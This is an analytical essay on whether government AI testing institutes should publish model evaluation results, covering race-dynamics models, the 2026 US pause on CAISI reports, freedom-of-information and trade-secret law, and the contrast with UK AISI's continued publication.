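A developer cannot learn its exact position from a government report. The institutes' estimates of how far Chinese models lag differed by months, and they mostly left out unreleased models, which also count in a race between laboratories. Readers therefore know more than their own capability but less than everyone's. The race models do not show that a vague and partly outdated report has the same effect as perfect knowledge.

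The comparison with complete ignorance is also unrealistic, because rivals already hold beliefs about each other, some of them wrong. For example, an American company that believed DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro would have thought the race much closer than CAISI found it to be.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that underestimates its lead takes more risk than it needs to. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5 but believes its lead is only 0.1. With e = 1, it sets its safety at 0.1 and wins with a 90% risk of disaster. If a credible report corrects the mistake, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5 and still win, which reduces the risk to 50%. This is the best argument in the race models for publishing comparisons. But a developer that wrongly believes it has a comfortable lead may abandon its precautions when it learns the truth.

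There is some sign of the reassuring effect in public debate, where an American analyst used the joint assessment to answer Moonshot's claims about K3. It is not known whether this led any company or official to hurry less.

The effect on the trailing side is harder to predict. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a team that is far behind to compete less, but people may not behave that way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe development can result from early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk.

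If developers react similarly, a report that a Chinese company is eight months behind could reassure Washington and increase the pressure in Beijing. The experiment is only loosely comparable, though. Participants who chose unsafely put only themselves at risk, while the race models assume a disaster that harms everyone. A company also has many more than two options, including buying more computing power or concentrating on cheaper models.

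Confidence can also be a problem for the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In explaining its assumptions, the paper notes that predictable outcomes might encourage a confident front-runner to race, whereas uncertainty can leave neither side sure of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader can use its advantage to be more careful. If governments really can only pause completely or race, a leader sure of its advantage may use it to finish first.

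During the early nuclear race, the US government published news of a rival's progress. American predictions of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb had ranged from two years to never, and by 1949 most people expected it to take another five to ten years. In September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had already tested one. Four months later, he ordered an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, against most scientific opinion.

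In his Carnegie Council talk, Gordin said the Soviet test gave people who had wanted to escalate all along, such as the physicist Edward Teller, a powerful new argument. He also thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had not. Schweber and colleagues warn against treating the test as the cause of everything that followed in the Cold War. The case fits the fear that a close race makes both sides hurry, although the people who hurried had wanted to escalate before the test.

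The race models also omit much of what a test report can contain. They fix each team's capability at the start, so a trailing team cannot learn anything that helps it catch up, whereas Soviet engineers did learn such things from the Smyth report. Teams in the models also learn only about capability, while some government reports cover safeguards too. A company that sees a competitor taking precautions may feel less pressure to drop its own, and the opponent's behavior did influence participants in the experiment. But the assessment of Kimi K3 mostly covered how well the model could attack, so a competitor would have learned much less from it about how careful Moonshot had been.

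## Who decides what is published, and why did the United States largely stop?

A test result reaches the public only if the institute chooses to publish it and neither the developer nor the institute's government stops it. Until June 2026, the American and British institutes worked in much the same way. Since then, the White House has halted most American reports on American models, while UK AISI has continued to publish.

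### What the agreements cover

In August 2024, US AISI signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that set the terms for its access to their major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. FedScoop reported that the American and British institutes would also together give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

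CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

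No publicly known clause covers the review of a report before publication. In 2024 the institutes gave developers their findings before publication, which let the companies correct errors and fix weaknesses. But outsiders don't know whether a company can delete a passage or block a report. Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had redacted material, but readers of a government report have no assurance that they would be told about redactions.

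### What the law protects

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained "from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Before releasing a company's information, an agency normally has to notify the company and let it object.

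A developer's description of its training methods would easily fit Exemption 4. A test score fits less well, because the company supplied the model but the government produced the score. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not withhold details of its emergency loans to banks, because the Fed had generated those details itself by making the loans and had not obtained them from the banks. A journalist could make the same argument about CAISI's scores, and a developer could reply that a score reveals the properties of a confidential product. No court is known to have decided the question for AI tests.

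The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Its wording covers what officials learn from their own department's examinations, so it fits test results better than Exemption 4 does. An official who wanted to publish an unreleased model's score would have a strong reason to get the developer's consent first.

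In the United Kingdom, section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts trade secrets and information whose disclosure is likely to harm someone's commercial interests. The exemption applies whoever produced the information, so a score could qualify. But the government must still release it unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it, a test that Exemption 4 doesn't include.

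These freedom of information laws mainly govern what an institute must hand over on request. They neither require it to write a public report nor stop it from publishing one with the developer's agreement. A developer's influence probably still comes mainly from its ability to refuse the next test.

### Why a developer may want publication

Publishing a report reveals something to competitors, but it also provides evidence that customers may trust more than the developer's own claims. Anthropic reprinted UK AISI's conclusions about Mythos 5, including the model's failure on the industrial range. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in early June 2026, about a week before news of the halt.

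Economists use a process they call unraveling to explain why good results tend to be published. Suppose four companies know that their safeguards would score 80, 60, 40 and 20, while buyers know the four scores but not which company has which. If no company publishes, buyers assume each scores 50, the average, so the companies with 80 and 60 gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the other two average 30, so the company with 40 publishes too. Buyers can now work out that the last company scores 20, even if it publishes nothing.

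It works only if everyone agrees which scores are good. Nearly all buyers like a high score for safeguards, but a high score for hacking impresses some customers and alarms governments. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to tell Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), another company had apparently warned the department that foreign adversaries could get round the models' limits on finding software flaws. If so, one company's knowledge of another's weakness led to government action, though nobody has linked that knowledge to a government test report.

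### How the United States stopped

The institute was already unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he took the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also required them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

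The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure would govern that access. The order expressly bars the use of this section to create a compulsory license.

The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role. It does not require CAISI to stop publishing, and the classified process covers only cyber abilities, whereas CAISI's reports also covered subjects such as mathematics and programming.

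On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

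Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter dated 26 June, which his office released on 30 June. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and benchmark developers, and that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed DeepSeek's security weaknesses. He wanted the NSA to work with CAISI rather than either replacing the other.

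CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July and its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 on 23 July, so the pause did not cover everything. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), an account of the Journal's story, described the halt as covering reports on the capabilities of "leading AI models". The Chinese models were behind the American leaders, so they may have fallen outside it.

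### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that allied governments and companies not invited to the briefings did not know what the framework contained.

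Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, based on leaks from people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed-weight models with the most advanced abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During the government's review, few employees would have access to a model, and detailed logs would record who used it.

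More than two dozen organizations from the left and right urged the White House to release the text of its AI framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The group supports rigorous testing, but sued because it fears that an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies could use a secret process to favor some over others (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

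The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it withheld the records that the group most wanted. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of them:

- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for national security, for information protected by another law, and for internal deliberations and legal advice.
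- A draft of the executive order dated 24 May, which it withheld under the exemption for deliberations and legal advice.
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming the trusted partners for a covered model. For these the government cited Exemption 4 as well as national security, because it had derived the names from confidential customer lists.

The national security exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified. In August, the official quoted by Axios seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. No court is known to have ruled on the exemptions.

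The lawsuit shows how the government now uses commercial confidentiality in this area. So far, the government has relied on Exemption 4 to protect customer lists, not information about a model's abilities. The lawsuit does not concern CAISI's test reports, and none of the withheld records is a set of scores.

By autumn the institute, now called CAISSI, was closer to the White House. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. An Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November added that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had no permanent leader, and Congress had been asking since August why the institute's public reports had stopped.

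The Associated Press also wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is true of its reports on American models but not of those on Chinese ones.

### What reason did officials give?

No official has publicly explained the halt. When the Wall Street Journal asked, a White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. According to Gizmodo, the Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but that is not an official statement that misuse was the reason.

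Misuse is also a separate concern from rivals learning what American models can do. A criminal who reads that Mythos Preview can take over a small network learns which model to look for but still needs access to it, while a rival developer learns how good its own model has to be. A government worried about misuse would mainly withhold attack methods and ways to bypass safeguards, while one worried about rivals would withhold scores and comparisons.

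The order comes closest to the second worry in its statement of purpose, which includes protecting American "ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* paraphrased this as protecting "technological advantages". Neither text connects the aim to CAISI's reports. Budd also accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or sabotage it with poisoned data and malicious prompts, but a foreign government cannot do either by reading a table of scores.

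CAISI's conduct after June also counts against the idea that the halt was meant to hide American capabilities. Its July table of GLM-5.2 scores included a score for Mythos Preview that most rivals could not have produced themselves. This may have been an oversight, but if CAISI had a policy of keeping American scores from rivals, it would surely have applied it to that table first.

Competition between agencies is another possible reason. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Because CAISI was not publishing, nobody could compare public results from it with the classified ones.

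Public scores could also help outsiders guess the classified threshold. In CAISI's July table, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%. If it became known that the NSA had designated Mythos Preview as a covered model but not GPT-5.5, a reader could infer that the threshold lay between their scores, and each further designation would narrow the range. A developer could then try to stay just below the threshold, and a foreign government would learn what level of hacking ability worries the NSA. This would be a sensible reason for a pause while the agencies set the threshold, but no official is known to have given it.

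### Public reports on Chinese models, private ones on American models

American models still appear in CAISI's reports, but only for comparison. The reports examine specific failures of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, as the 2024 reports did for Sonnet and o1, but no American report since June has examined an American model's failures in this way.

A reasonable explanation for the difference is that CAISI can download most of the Chinese models, while American developers hand over closed-weight models under confidentiality terms. The AI Action Plan also calls for reports on Chinese models, and the secret framework does not cover open-weight models.

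The result is still lopsided, because a government that publishes only on foreign products will mostly publish bad news about them, even if every score is correct. Foreign buyers already had reason to suspect political motives after Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek, and the halt gives them another. The halt also makes the reports less useful to American buyers, who can read about a Chinese model's weak refusals but have no new report as detailed on the American model they are more likely to buy.

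Chinese developers lose less from the halt than it might seem, because they still get official assessments of their own models and of how far those models trail the leading American ones.

### What does American silence protect while Britain publishes?

UK AISI has published three reports on named American models since September, the latest on the Astra models and the Zero Energy range. OpenAI let the institute test the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the company evidently still cooperates with a tester that publishes its findings.

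When two institutes can obtain the same finding, it stays secret only if neither publishes it. By halting publication, the United States therefore protects only findings that no one else releases, as the table shows.

| Information about an American model | Other public sources | What the halt still hides |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to attack whole networks | UK AISI | Little, for models that UK AISI tests |
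| Scores on public benchmarks | Developers, researchers, customers | Mainly scores with safeguards disabled |
| Scores on CAISI's held-out tests | CAISI's reports on Chinese models | Scores for models not used as references |
| Detailed biology results | Some developers' own reports | Most of the government's findings |

Results from the classified cyber tests would stay secret under the order even if CAISI resumed its reports.

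The protection in the first row depends on decisions in London. UK AISI might not test a model, or might publish only part of what it finds. If American officials didn't want UK AISI to publish either, they could ask it not to or press companies to limit British access, but there is no public evidence that they have done so. Axios could not establish in August whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the framework, and the British government did not respond to its questions.

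When the United States doesn't publish, readers lose a second opinion. The two institutes' matching results on GLM-5.2's cyber ability made each finding more credible. For GPT-6.2 Astra, readers have only one government's result, and outsiders don't know whether CAISSI got the same one.

### The weapons-test reports

The Pentagon made a similar decision on 30 July 2026, when it removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports by its independent weapons-testing office. The Pentagon argued that AI could turn the public data into classified intelligence, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports*, a summary of a Federal News Network story.

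The worry is that compiling reports can reveal more than any one of them does. For example, one report might mention a radar's trouble in heavy rain, and another, ten years later, might list the ships that still carry it. Neither fact is very sensitive, but together they suggest when and where to attack. An analyst might have needed months to find such pairs in 25 years of reports, but an AI model could search for them in hours.

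Compilation also works on AI test reports. With only a few documents and some arithmetic, a reader can put a probable name to one of the unnamed results in the Kimi K3 report, or compare two versions of Opus using reports about Chinese models. This gives the reader a better picture of a competitor, but not a way to attack anyone.

Weapons also last longer than AI models. A flaw in a ship's radar may matter for decades, so a 20-year-old report can still be worth reading. Most AI scores from 2024 are now only of historical interest. Compilation is therefore a stronger reason to protect weapons reports than to protect AI scores, except where the AI reports reveal something lasting, such as the government's methods or thresholds.

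The removal may not have achieved much even for weapons. The reports had been public for years, so any foreign intelligence service that wanted them had time to save copies. Contractors and independent analysts who used the reports to judge military programs lost access. Critics pointed out that the Pentagon had recently cut the staff who do this oversight, and questioned whether the removal complied with transparency laws. The Defense Department replied that it would still meet its legal duties.

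The instruction to CAISI concerned new reports, so it avoids the problem of old copies. But the compilation argument has no obvious limit for either old or new reports. Almost any public fact could become sensitive when combined with enough others, and the argument gets stronger as AI gets better at combining them. A government that accepts the argument needs some way to judge how much each new document adds, or it will end up withholding nearly everything.

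### The arguments on each side

Officials have good reasons to keep some material secret. Publishing the tasks in a private test would ruin the test, and publishing an unfixed way around a model's safeguards could help an attacker within hours. Secrecy may also get the government better information, since companies might tell more to an institute that doesn't publish its findings, just as Anthropic shared information with METR in return for the right to redact.

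None of this requires withholding the main scores. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy contained no usable attack, but officials could still base a public warning on it. American hospitals and local utilities could read the report too. Their own government has published no recent equivalent, although the executive order lists rural hospitals and community banks among the operators it is meant to help.

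The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety. American regulators crash cars into walls, analyze the results and publish them, and car makers have to accept that competitors will read them. The comparison supports publishing results on AI safeguards, because a developer that copied a rival's better protections would make everyone safer, much as a car maker can learn from crash ratings how to sell a safer car. It gives much weaker support for publishing hacking scores, because a competitor might learn from them how strong an attacker its own model could become.

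Publication also lets outsiders judge the tester. Readers can repeat some of the tests behind CAISI's reports on Chinese models, but not those behind a classified result. This matters more now that the center's officials answer informally to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the center's findings could be changed or toned down to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. Both could be true, and outsiders would struggle to tell without published reports.

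Congress could get much of what it needs from confidential briefings, as the British committee proposed to Anthropic. That would allow some oversight without giving rivals anything new. But the briefings would not help a bank choosing between two American models, or a researcher who suspects a test was badly designed.
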